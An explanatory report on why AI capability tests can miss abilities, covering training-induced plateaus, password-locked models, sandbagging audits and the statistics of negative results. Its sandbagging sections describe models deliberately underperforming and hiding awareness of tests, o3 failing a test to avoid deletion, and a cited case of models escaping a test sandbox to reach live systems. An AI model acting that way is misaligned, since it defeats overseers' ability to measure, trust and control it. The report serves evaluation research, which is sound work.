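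Several attempts are only useful if someone can pick out the good one. Li and colleagues found that going from one attempt to four increased the share of tasks with at least one correct answer by about half, but models often failed to recognise which answer was correct. This failure may offer little reassurance about dangerous capabilities, because a person trying to break into a computer can make ten attempts and will notice if one works.

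METR found something similar with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. According to joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researchers were confident that the models of the time, such as o1-preview, would soon stop improving with more computation. Scores within a single attempt usually did level off, but the best score across attempts kept rising as the researchers added more, without levelling off as expected. On many of these tasks the model can see its own score, so a simple scaffold could have run the attempts one after another and submitted the best.

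Training can also produce a plateau. Developers often train models to reason by giving them problems with checkable answers and rewarding the correct ones. They usually limit the length of each answer during training to save money. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested how this limit affects three small models with public weights.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then compared it with the original model on 60 problems from the AIME competition:

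| Tokens allowed in the test | Original model | After training with an 8,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

At the training limit, the trained model was far better than the original. Above that limit, the trained model hardly improved, and the original overtook it. The same reversal occurred in all three model families. On science and programming questions, the trained models usually lost much less at high budgets, and in a few cases they gained.

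The trained models could have written more in the test, but they rarely did. With 64,000 tokens available, the version of Qwen trained with an 8,000-token limit used about 6,200 on average, while the original used 27,300. The researchers also took a version trained with a 4,000-token limit, removed its final answer and prompted it to keep reasoning, up to four times. Its AIME score with 64,000 tokens available did not change.

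The cause seems to be that the training gave no reward for answers cut off by the limit, which discouraged long reasoning. When Zavidnyi and colleagues used easier training problems, which need less reasoning, the trained model's deficit at 64,000 tokens shrank from 22.3 to 6.8 points. Training on artificially truncated examples reproduced the effect, but training on naturally short ones did not.

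A tester who saw only the right-hand column would find a convincing plateau. The curve is flat over a fourfold increase in tokens, few runs are likely to reach the cap, and prompting the model to continue doesn't help. If the task were dangerous, these results would support a claim that nobody could get much further with this model just by using more tokens. They would be weaker evidence about someone who has the weights and can train the model further, because it scored 22 points higher before this training. Zavidnyi and colleagues did not test whether more training would restore the lost performance.

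It is also unclear how much of this applies to the largest models, whose developers may use much higher limits in training. But testers can look for warning signs. Zavidnyi and colleagues recommend reporting the length of a model's answers as well as its accuracy at several budgets. If a model stops after using a tenth of its token budget, raising the cap won't show whether it could have done more.

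## Models that withhold a capability during testing

A capability curve can also stay flat because the model can do the task but doesn't do it in the test. Researchers call this sandbagging if the model deliberately underperforms. The results look the same as if the model lacked the skill, and raising the token limit may not change them.

### Unreached and withheld capabilities

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines when a model has a capability it doesn't show. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers on a representative set of tasks. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would get good answers from it. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the capability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a translation test. A capability is *hidden* from a tester who doesn't know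 any prompt that brings it out.

A hidden capability may be unreached, meaning that the test lacked something the model needed, such as tokens, tools or a better prompt. It may also be withheld, meaning that the model had what it needed but did worse than it could because of something about the test or the task.

More tokens can be enough for a model to show a capability it didn't reach with fewer, as they were on The Last Ones. But they won't help if the model fails whenever a task looks like a test, because the task will still look like one after 100 million tokens. The tester has to change the conditions instead, as with malware that reacts to its sandbox. Repeated attempts might expose a model that withholds a capability inconsistently, but not one that withholds it every time.

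A model may withhold a capability because of its developer's actions rather than its own plan. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could train a model to mislead evaluators, or could try to remove a dangerous skill and only suppress it. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the first case to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. "Sandbagging" poorly describes a failed removal, but the risk is similar because someone else may later restore the skill.

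### Capabilities locked behind a password

To find out how often an elicitation method misses a hidden capability, researchers need models whose hidden capabilities they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained such models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the performance without the password.

The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions.

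The most effective method was supervised fine-tuning, or training a model on examples of good answers. On tasks with long answers, a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Examples from one subject often restored performance in another, as long as the researchers had locked both.

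The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model usually performed well below its level with the password, however many examples the researchers used. This is a problem when testing a capability that exceeds what people or older models can demonstrate.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining mistakes, provided the weak model that the locked model imitated was good enough. In mathematics, the imitated model was so poor that the locked model found few correct solutions for training to reinforce. One version of the method generated 32,000 answers in total, so generating many answers did not make up for having a poor model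 to imitate.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on password-locked models, including putting worked examples in the prompt, training the models not to refuse requests, and supervised fine-tuning. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods that trained the model were generally the most effective. Taylor and colleagues cite *The Elicitation Game* as evidence that a few training examples are enough to restore a locked capability.

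### The 2025 auditing game

In these experiments, the researchers knew they were working on a locked model. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, studied the harder case, in which testers don't know whether a model is hiding anything. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team of three or four people had to identify the ones that sandbagged.

Both sandbagging models had 70 billion parameters and imitated a model with 8 billion. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test, while Oak underperformed only on hacking puzzles. The red team also gave some of the models harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to confuse the blue team.

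The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
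| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a harmless one. By this rule, the blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The scoring also gave the team a reason to exaggerate, so its percentages shouldn't be taken too literally.

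After 160 hours, the blue team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts because Cedar made the sort of mistakes a weaker model makes. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team knew to be harmless, padded to appear larger. The team suspected Yew because it expected a larger model to do better.

Prompting was also misleading. The blue team looked for prompts that raised a model's score by a surprising amount, but harmless models often improved just as much, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task.

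The estimate for Cedar rose in the second phase because of supervised fine-tuning. Training on one correct example of a test restored Cedar's full performance on it. The blue team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking puzzles. When Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, although the password raised it by only 13 points. Training can evidently add performance that the model was not withholding.

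Fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because it can also raise the scores of harmless models. Baobab, which was harmless, improved by 10 points on difficult science questions after training, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Evaluators can use the score after training to judge what a model can do, but to judge whether it can be trusted, they also have to decide why the earlier score was lower.

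The training also had to be on the right task. Training on examples from other tests improved Cedar on the hacking puzzles but did not improve Oak, which withheld more selectively. Training the models not to refuse requests did not help, although it had worked in earlier studies, including the one by Hofstätter and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier researchers often used training data much closer to the test.

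### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Jang and colleagues made locked models that resisted reinforcement learning far better than those of Greenblatt and colleagues. Jang's group trained a model with 14 billion parameters to underperform on particular tasks, in some experiments only when the prompt contained a sign of a safety test. On programming problems, the model's code passed about 65% of the checks without the sign and 20% with it.

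Reinforcement learning raised the score of a weakly locked version to two or three times its starting level, but a strongly locked version barely improved. On biosecurity questions, a locked model became less accurate in the test condition as training went on, even though the training rewarded accuracy. A third model, locked on a different programming task, stayed well below its original level for more than 500 training steps, while a model that was only told to underperform recovered within 100.

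These failures have the same cause as the earlier one in mathematics. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen good answers that the model almost never gives, so running it for longer may achieve very little.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on good answers, restored the biosecurity score in 10 steps, using 2,560 correct examples, and the programming score in about 100 steps. Jang and colleagues took the programming examples from a smaller model and kept only the good ones. Testers may therefore be able to use a weaker model's best work if they can reliably recognise it. Jang and colleagues treat the result as a basic check, since suitable examples may not exist for the capabilities that worry evaluators most.

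Two papers from August 2026 restored locked capabilities without changing the model's weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* used about 40 pairs of recordings of a model's internal activity. In each pair, one recording was made while the model answered honestly and the other while it sandbagged. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* reused internal data that the model had stored while reading a prompt with the password. Both methods depend on having seen the model behave honestly, so a tester who doesn't know how to get honest behaviour, or whether the model is sandbagging, would have trouble applying them.

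Researchers have also looked for signs of withholding in models' answers. A model that knows nothing about a set of four-option questions should get about 25% right by guessing. A score reliably below that suggests the model knows the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use the same principle to detect patients who exaggerate memory problems. But according to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. This can leave the score near 25%, so a model that appears to be guessing may still be withholding what it knows.

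### What planted cases can show

Planting a capability gives testers something they rarely have, a known right answer. They can then measure how often a method fails:

*miss rate = planted capabilities the method failed to restore ÷ all planted capabilities*

Estimating how often a method detects sandbagging requires testing it on many models built to withhold a capability. Fine-tuning on one example caught both sandbagging models in the final auditing game, but a method that misses half of all such models would still catch both a quarter of the time. Taylor and colleagues say they can't give reliable detection rates because they had only ten models, including those in a trial game, and one blue team.

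A miss rate also applies only to the kind of withholding that researchers planted. Reinforcement learning often worked on the models of Greenblatt and colleagues but failed on the strongly locked models of Jang and colleagues. If a method's success varies this much between planted locks, its miss rate on either is weak evidence about withholding that nobody planted.

A capability that a model withholds naturally could be harder to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password is a simple condition, whereas a natural one might depend on the context in complicated ways. Their models had also received special training in the locked skill, which may have made it easier to bring back. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards.

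Real models that withhold a capability could also be easier to detect than models trained to do so for an experiment. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform automatically, but a real model might have to work out when and how to underperform, and testers could read any of that reasoning it writes down. However, a model that understands what the testers are trying to do might adapt to their methods, which a password-locked model does not.

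### Whether current models recognise tests and underperform

To underperform only during tests, a model has to recognise when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the scale used earlier for the malware classifier, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

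These scores measure what models can recognise when asked. A model doing a task might never consider the question, and Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues regard the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which the researchers did not test. They also did not study whether models act on the answer.

Models don't always say when they recognise a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but revealed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Anthropic, however, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Even so, a transcript without such a remark is poor evidence that the model mistook the test for real use.

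There is much less evidence that models underperform when they recognise a test. O'Brien's clearest example comes from a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's o3 was given a chemistry test and a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

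The note gave o3 a more explicit reason to fail than ordinary tests do. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet of them trying to do so spontaneously. When UK AISI searched its records of past tests, it found some cases of models recognising tests or quietly avoiding tasks, but no sandbagging. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had also found no sandbagging.

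These reports are themselves negative findings. AISI searched its records for overt signs of sandbagging, but Cedar sandbagged without showing any. The red team had to train Cedar specifically to do this, and Taylor and colleagues think current models probably couldn't reliably sandbag undetected without such training, though they can't rule it out. The reports are therefore some evidence against sandbagging, but weaker evidence than if the same searches had found most planted cases.

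A tester can check more directly by giving a model the same questions under different conditions. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes adding a notice to some questions saying that the test is for dangerous capabilities and that a high score will lead to those capabilities being removed. If the model does worse on these questions, the tester can show that it is withholding some ability, even without knowing how well it could do. The comparison would miss a model that also underperforms without the notice.

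A model that recognises a test can also score higher, for example by finding a way to cheat. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* mentions that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during a hacking test and gained access to some live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A later analysis concluded that the models had been trying to get a higher score. Developers usually train models to succeed at tasks, so a model that recognises a test will not necessarily try to fail it.

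### How far the comparison with malware holds

*Evasive Intelligence* (Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published comparison between malware analysis and AI testing. They argue that the tester is part of the environment in which a program or AI agent operates. If an agent can tell that it is being tested, it may behave differently there than it would elsewhere.

They consider this plausible when an agent works over many steps, can examine its surroundings with tools, and benefits from appearing safe. Tools make the problem worse by giving the agent more information about where it is. The agent only has to judge whether its actions have real consequences, so it doesn't need to understand the test in detail.

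To make tests realistic, Aonzo and colleagues recommend giving the agent the interfaces it would have in real use while blocking any action that can't be undone. They also recommend running the same task with different tools and scaffolds and reporting the worst result, because an average would hide a single condition in which the model stopped withholding the capability. For a dangerous capability, the worst result is the highest score. After release, they suggest that testers repeat their checks at unpredictable times.

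These recommendations are reasonable, but each additional condition uses tokens and staff time that could go to longer runs. Aonzo and colleagues don't discuss how to divide a budget between more conditions and longer runs, or how long a test should last. They mention time only as something that evasive software can exploit, for example by stalling. Most of the article is about whether agents behave safely, and only a short passage covers models that underperform in capability tests.

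Aonzo and colleagues stress that they aren't calling AI agents malware, and this difference affects how a tester should interpret a failure. Malware authors have an obvious reason to hide what their programs do, and many try to, so an analyst can reasonably treat evasion as a common explanation for a quiet run. For AI models, there are laboratory demonstrations and cases like o3's, but AISI and Anthropic found no sandbagging when they searched for it. When a current model fails a task, lack of ability or poor elicitation is a more likely explanation than sandbagging, so a tester who suspects sandbagging needs evidence.

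Malware analysts can also inspect a program's code for functions that didn't run. AI testers have tried to detect withholding from a model's internal activity, but the results are less dependable. In the auditing game, these measurements correctly pointed to Cedar but also raised false alarms, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later work in which the results of such measurements varied between models and often didn't carry over to other kinds of deception.

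AI testers can train the model to cooperate, an option with no close equivalent in malware analysis. Outside testers who lack the access to do this can only prompt the model and read transcripts, the methods that led the blue team to recommend Cedar.

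## What can be inferred when a test finds nothing

If a model fails repeatedly, testers can put an upper bound on how often it succeeds under the test's conditions. The failures are weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because that inference also depends on how likely the test was to reveal it. Both calculations are simple, but testers often can't justify the numbers they use in them.

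### The success rate that failures leave open

Suppose a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *s*, and one attempt doesn't affect another. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is then (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the highest success rate at which this would still happen 5% of the time:

*upper limit at 95% confidence = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n*

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the approximation, known as the rule of three, in a medical journal in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it when there are more than 30 observations. AI testers usually have fewer, so they should use the exact formula.

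| Failures in a row | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

AI tests often run each task five times, and five failures are compatible with a model that succeeds almost half the time. Surgeons have also read too much into small numbers. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk of such an outcome ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series.

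The limit applies to a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds on 26% of attempts, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failed tests therefore rule out very little for an attacker with the same resources as the tester. To show that ten attempts would succeed less than 10% of the time, a tester needs about 285 failures. At AISI's average price of $10 a run, 285 runs would cost about $2,850 for one hacking puzzle and $200,000 for all 71, compared with $3,500 for five runs of each.

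The result applies only to the budget, protocol and tasks that the testers used. After 300 failures, the success rate under the token cap is probably below 1%, but the same model might succeed most of the time with a higher cap. The formula also assumes that the tester chose the number of attempts in advance, although other rules allow testers to check the data repeatedly as they go.

### What counts as one attempt

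Five failures on each of 71 puzzles make 355 failures. If the failures were independent, the upper limit on the average success rate across puzzles of this kind would be 0.8%. For any one puzzle, the limit is still 45%.

The failures are probably not independent either, since a model that misunderstands a puzzle once is likely to do so again. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a standard correction from survey statistics:

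*effective number of attempts = actual number ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)*

Here *m* is the number of attempts in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 to 1. With five attempts per puzzle and a correlation of 0.5, the 355 attempts give about as much information as 118 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 2.5%. This correction is approximate, but it is better than treating every attempt as independent.

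Kaur also points out that an expert who writes a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt to elicit the behaviour. A second attempt would mean starting again, preferably with a different person who knows nothing about the first. By this count, a team that spends a month improving one scaffold has a sample of one, however many runs it makes. The formula gives an upper limit of 95% after one failed attempt, so there must be some other reason to treat the month's work as evidence, such as the team's record with similar models.

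Developers' reports use different units, which makes the counting harder. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares reports of zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's figure was for repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counted tasks and allowed the model 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a task as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. Entering the number of tasks into the formula gives a limit on the share of tasks a model can solve within the allowed attempts, not on its success rate per attempt.

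In a long task, a model may also never reach the later stages, so the test won't show what it can do there. Testers can divide such a task into steps and start the model from a prepared position at each one. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalysed a 2024 test in which Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. They calculated how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

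The answer is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, because it then needs four successes in a row. It is only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure and can collect the four successes one at a time. Real intrusions may often be closer to the second case, since a stolen password can still work after the next step has failed.

Both figures assume the agent would do no better at a step in real use than it did when started from the prepared position. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test doesn't check this. They also cite earlier research which found that estimates from separate steps can understate how often a model completes the whole task.

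### The chance that the capability is there anyway

The upper limit describes how often a model might succeed. People deciding whether to release it usually also want to know how likely it is to have the capability. Bayes' rule gives the answer from two numbers. One is *p*, the probability that the model has the capability, as judged before the test. The other is *d*, the detection probability, which is the chance that the test would reveal the capability if it were there. After a negative test:

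*remaining probability = p(1 − d) ÷ (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)*

Suppose 30 of 100 models can do something dangerous, and a test detects 80% of those and never flags the other 70. The test finds 24 dangerous models and misses 6, so 76 models test negative, and the probability that any one of them is dangerous is 6 in 76, or about 8%. If the test detects only half of the dangerous models, it misses 15, and the probability rises to 15 in 85, or about 18%.

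| Probability before the test | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 23% | 7% |

When a weak test finds nothing, the starting estimate barely changes. If only one sandbox in five would meet the conditions that trigger a program's malicious behavior, a single run has at most a 0.2 probability of detecting it. A clean run would then at best lower a 30% suspicion that the program is malicious to about 26%.

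For an AI model, the detection probability has two parts, much like the chance of seeing triggered behaviour in a sandbox:

*d = chance that the elicitation works on this model × chance of at least one success if it does*

Suppose the testers think there is a 70% chance that their scaffold and prompts would bring out the capability if the model has it, and that the model would then succeed in 10% of attempts. Ten attempts give a detection probability of 46%, so if all of them fail, a 30% prior that the model has the capability falls to 19%. With 300 attempts, at least one success is almost certain if the elicitation works, so the detection probability approaches 70%, and 300 failures would reduce the same prior to 11%. Further attempts would make almost no difference because they can't help if the scaffold is wrong, but trying a new scaffold might lower the probability further.

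The starting probability matters too, and it is partly a judgement. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk of a serious reaction, more than ten times the old agent's known risk of 0.15%. If doctors had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, they could be 95% sure that its risk was below 0.11%.

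Winkler and colleagues found that with no events in ten trials, different supposedly neutral starting assumptions could put the upper limit on the event's probability anywhere from almost zero to 24%. An AI tester usually has better information, such as how close the previous model came to succeeding. If that model completed most of the steps in an attack, its successor's failure should be surprising, and poor elicitation becomes a more likely explanation.

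### Estimating the detection probability

Testers rarely know *d*, but they can estimate it by planting a capability in a model and measuring how often the test finds it, as researchers have done with password-locked models. Medical researchers would call this a positive control. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them, and that a negative result can't be weighed without that figure.

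The zero-success formula also applies to planted cases, with misses in place of successes. If a method finds all of ten planted capabilities, its true miss rate could be as high as 26%, so the tester can rely on a detection probability of only 74%. Showing a detection probability of at least 95% takes 59 planted cases without a miss. It is also unknown how closely planted cases resemble natural ones, and testing more planted cases won't settle that.

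The detection probability also depends on how capable the model is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this with a scale of danger from 0 to 10. Tests cover different parts of the scale, and each part has a sensitivity, meaning how readily the tests there detect a model that has reached that level. Testers take the highest level they detect as their estimate, so it can be too low but not too high. If a model has passed a danger threshold, then:

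*chance of missing it = e^(−S)*

*S* is the sum of the sensitivities between the threshold and the model's true level. In one of the paper's invented examples, the threshold is at 5 and the sensitivity is about 0.5 per level. A model at level 10 then has *S* = 2.5, and the testers miss it 8% of the time. If the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to write harder tests, *S* falls to 0.9 and the testers miss the model about 40% of the time.

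A model that has only just crossed the threshold is harder to detect. At level 6, the testers would miss it 61% of the time in both examples. Extra tests below the threshold don't help, because the formula includes only the tests above it. An evaluator with a long list of easy tests may therefore be more confident than the tests justify.

Bova and colleagues assume that a failure on one test gives no information about the others. If one badly designed scaffold spoils all the tests, the true chance of a miss is higher than the one they calculate. They also looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and concluded that sensitivities were difficult to infer from the published results. Their formula is useful for comparing test plans, but nobody can yet use it to calculate the detection probability of an actual evaluation.

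### Limits of principle

Even a perfect record on planted cases wouldn't make a general detector possible. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus, which he defined as a program that infects other programs. The proof imagines that such a procedure exists and then builds a program to defeat it:

1. The program runs the detector on itself.
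2. If the detector answers "virus", the program does nothing, so the answer was wrong.
3. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects other files, so the answer was wrong again.

Cohen extended the argument from a program's code to its behaviour. Some programs infect others only after receiving a particular input, so an analyst would have to recognise those inputs before they could predict the behaviour.

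Running the program longer doesn't avoid the problem. Evans (2017) explains in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that for any number of steps an analyst might wait, there is a program that finishes one step later and could then start infecting files. But the proof shows only that every detector must be wrong about some programs. A detector could still be right about nearly all the programs people encounter, and Cohen himself noted that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it.

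The proof doesn't apply directly to a language model with a fixed limit on what it reads and writes. Such a model has a finite number of possible prompts, so someone could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens, so in practice AI testers, too, can only test a sample.

Sampling also becomes impractical when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this standard would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Observing one failure would therefore take over a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

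AI evaluators seldom need to rule out such low success rates, but people can make many attempts with a widely available model. If a million people each try an attack with a one-in-a-million success rate, at least one of them will probably succeed. Ruling out that rate for a single puzzle would take about 3 million failed runs, which would cost $30 million at AISI's average price.

Combining different tests helps only if they miss different models. If two tests each detect half of all dangerous models and their misses are independent, together they detect three-quarters. Finding nothing on either test would then reduce a 30% prior probability that a model is dangerous to about 10%. If both tests miss the same models, the second adds nothing, and the probability stays at the roughly 18% that remained after the first.

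Butler and Finelli describe the same problem in software that uses several separately written programs as a safeguard. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two programs should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. The real rate might be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. AI tests that share a scaffold or a team have more in common than those programs did.

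### Assumptions that testers have to defend

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers who rely on negative tests should have to publish the assumptions behind them and have outside experts review the justifications. For an existing model, they list three:

- **Threats:** the testers have considered every way in which the model could cause the harm.
- **Test tasks:** a model that fails the test task would also fail the real one.
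- **Elicitation:** the testers have brought out enough of the model's ability.

Cooling Tower shows how the second can fail, because an attacker who already had access to the industrial equipment could have skipped the office network where Claude Mythos Preview got stuck.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three assumptions when the danger is people misusing the model. Testers then only have to find what those people could find, and they can have advantages such as versions of the model without safety training. When the danger is a model acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart see no way to show that testers have done so.

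Some developers also use negative test results to argue that their next model will be safe. They test for precursor capabilities, which are skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. This argument requires seven further assumptions. The developer must have anticipated future threats, chosen test tasks that measure the precursors, and elicited those precursors adequately. The precursors must be necessary for the dangerous capability and appear early enough for someone to react. The developer must also track everything that makes models more capable and forecast its effect accurately. Barnett and Thiergart consider the tracking feasible, but say that nobody can currently justify the assumptions about the order and timing of capabilities.

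*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Its main example is a test of finding and exploiting a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded in 5% of cases. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model succeeded in 71% on the first attempt and in all of them with repeated attempts. A confidence interval around the original 5% could not have accounted for this improvement, because it would have assumed the original scaffold.

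The example shows that a detection probability can be much lower than testers believe, but not that it is always low or that testers can never estimate it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that an evaluation could in principle rule out misuse if the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers. Such a result would be a restricted kind of upper limit. They doubt that current evaluations meet this condition and warn that theft of the model's weights would remove much of the testers' advantage.

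### The case for a bounded claim

A claim with stated limits can be useful even if it doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability. A tester might report that 300 attempts at a task all failed, each using a particular scaffold and 50 million tokens, so the success rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. This evidence is relevant to a company worried about criminals with similar tools and less money, but much less relevant to whether an intelligence agency could misuse the model.

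Kaur argues that critics of AI safety tests tend to overlook how much a clean result can establish about common failures. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or 0.5%. At the higher rate, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, so finding none is evidence for the lower rate. Kaur calculates that finding none provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one.

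The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because both results favour the lower rate. In 520 answers, a rate of 0.5% should produce two or three harmful ones and a rate of 1% about five, so a single harmful answer also favours the lower rate. Finding none multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14, which is the more useful figure. If the rates were ten times lower, 0.05% and 0.1%, the same clean result would multiply the odds by only 1.3.

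The strength of the negative finding needed also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur uses a standard rule from decision theory. If releasing a dangerous model would be ten times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is dangerous are at most 1 to 10. If the probability that the model is dangerous was 30% before testing, the test must be able to detect about 77% of dangerous models. If the release would be 100 times as harmful, the test must detect 98%, and a tester would need to find roughly 130 planted capabilities without a miss to show that it does.

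## Published rules for deciding when to stop testing

The rule of three gives a valid upper limit only if testers fix the number of attempts in advance. In practice, they decide as results come in whether another run is worth the money. Researchers have published several rules for this decision, some for AI tests and others for nuclear reactors and ordinary software. Testers can often use these rules to tell when more of the same testing would add little, but the rules are much less useful for predicting what a different test might find.

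### The lowest cost per success

Irregular, the company that worked with AISI on the March 2026 hacking tests, proposed a measure of how economical a token budget is:

*cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes*

Testers calculate this figure at several caps and look for the cap where it is lowest. With a very low cap, hardly any runs succeed, so the figure is high. Raising the cap allows more runs to succeed, and the figure falls. Eventually the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has made a fatal mistake or cannot solve the problem, and the figure rises again. AISI and Irregular found this dip when they plotted their results for difficult tasks.

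Suppose a model attempts a task ten times and succeeds in four runs, after 6, 8, 9 and 30 million tokens. The other six runs continue until they reach the cap.

| Cap per run (tokens) | Successes | Tokens used in all ten runs | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0 | 50 million | undefined |
| 6 million | 1 | 60 million | 60 million |
| 9 million | 3 | 86 million | 29 million |
| 30 million | 4 | 233 million | 58 million |
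| 50 million | 4 | 353 million | 88 million |

A tester who uses the most economical cap, 9 million tokens, can conclude that this is about the cheapest way to get successes from this model with this scaffold. AISI suggests that stopping at the dip can maximise capability estimation without overspending, but here it misses the fourth success. An attacker who expects to earn far more than the tokens cost would have no reason to stop at 9 million.

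If no run succeeds, the calculation divides by zero at every cap, so it can't show which cap gives the lowest cost per success. The tester can only calculate a lower bound on the average cost of a success. For example, ten failures at $10 each are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, so a success could cost as little as $39 on average, assuming the scaffold stays the same.

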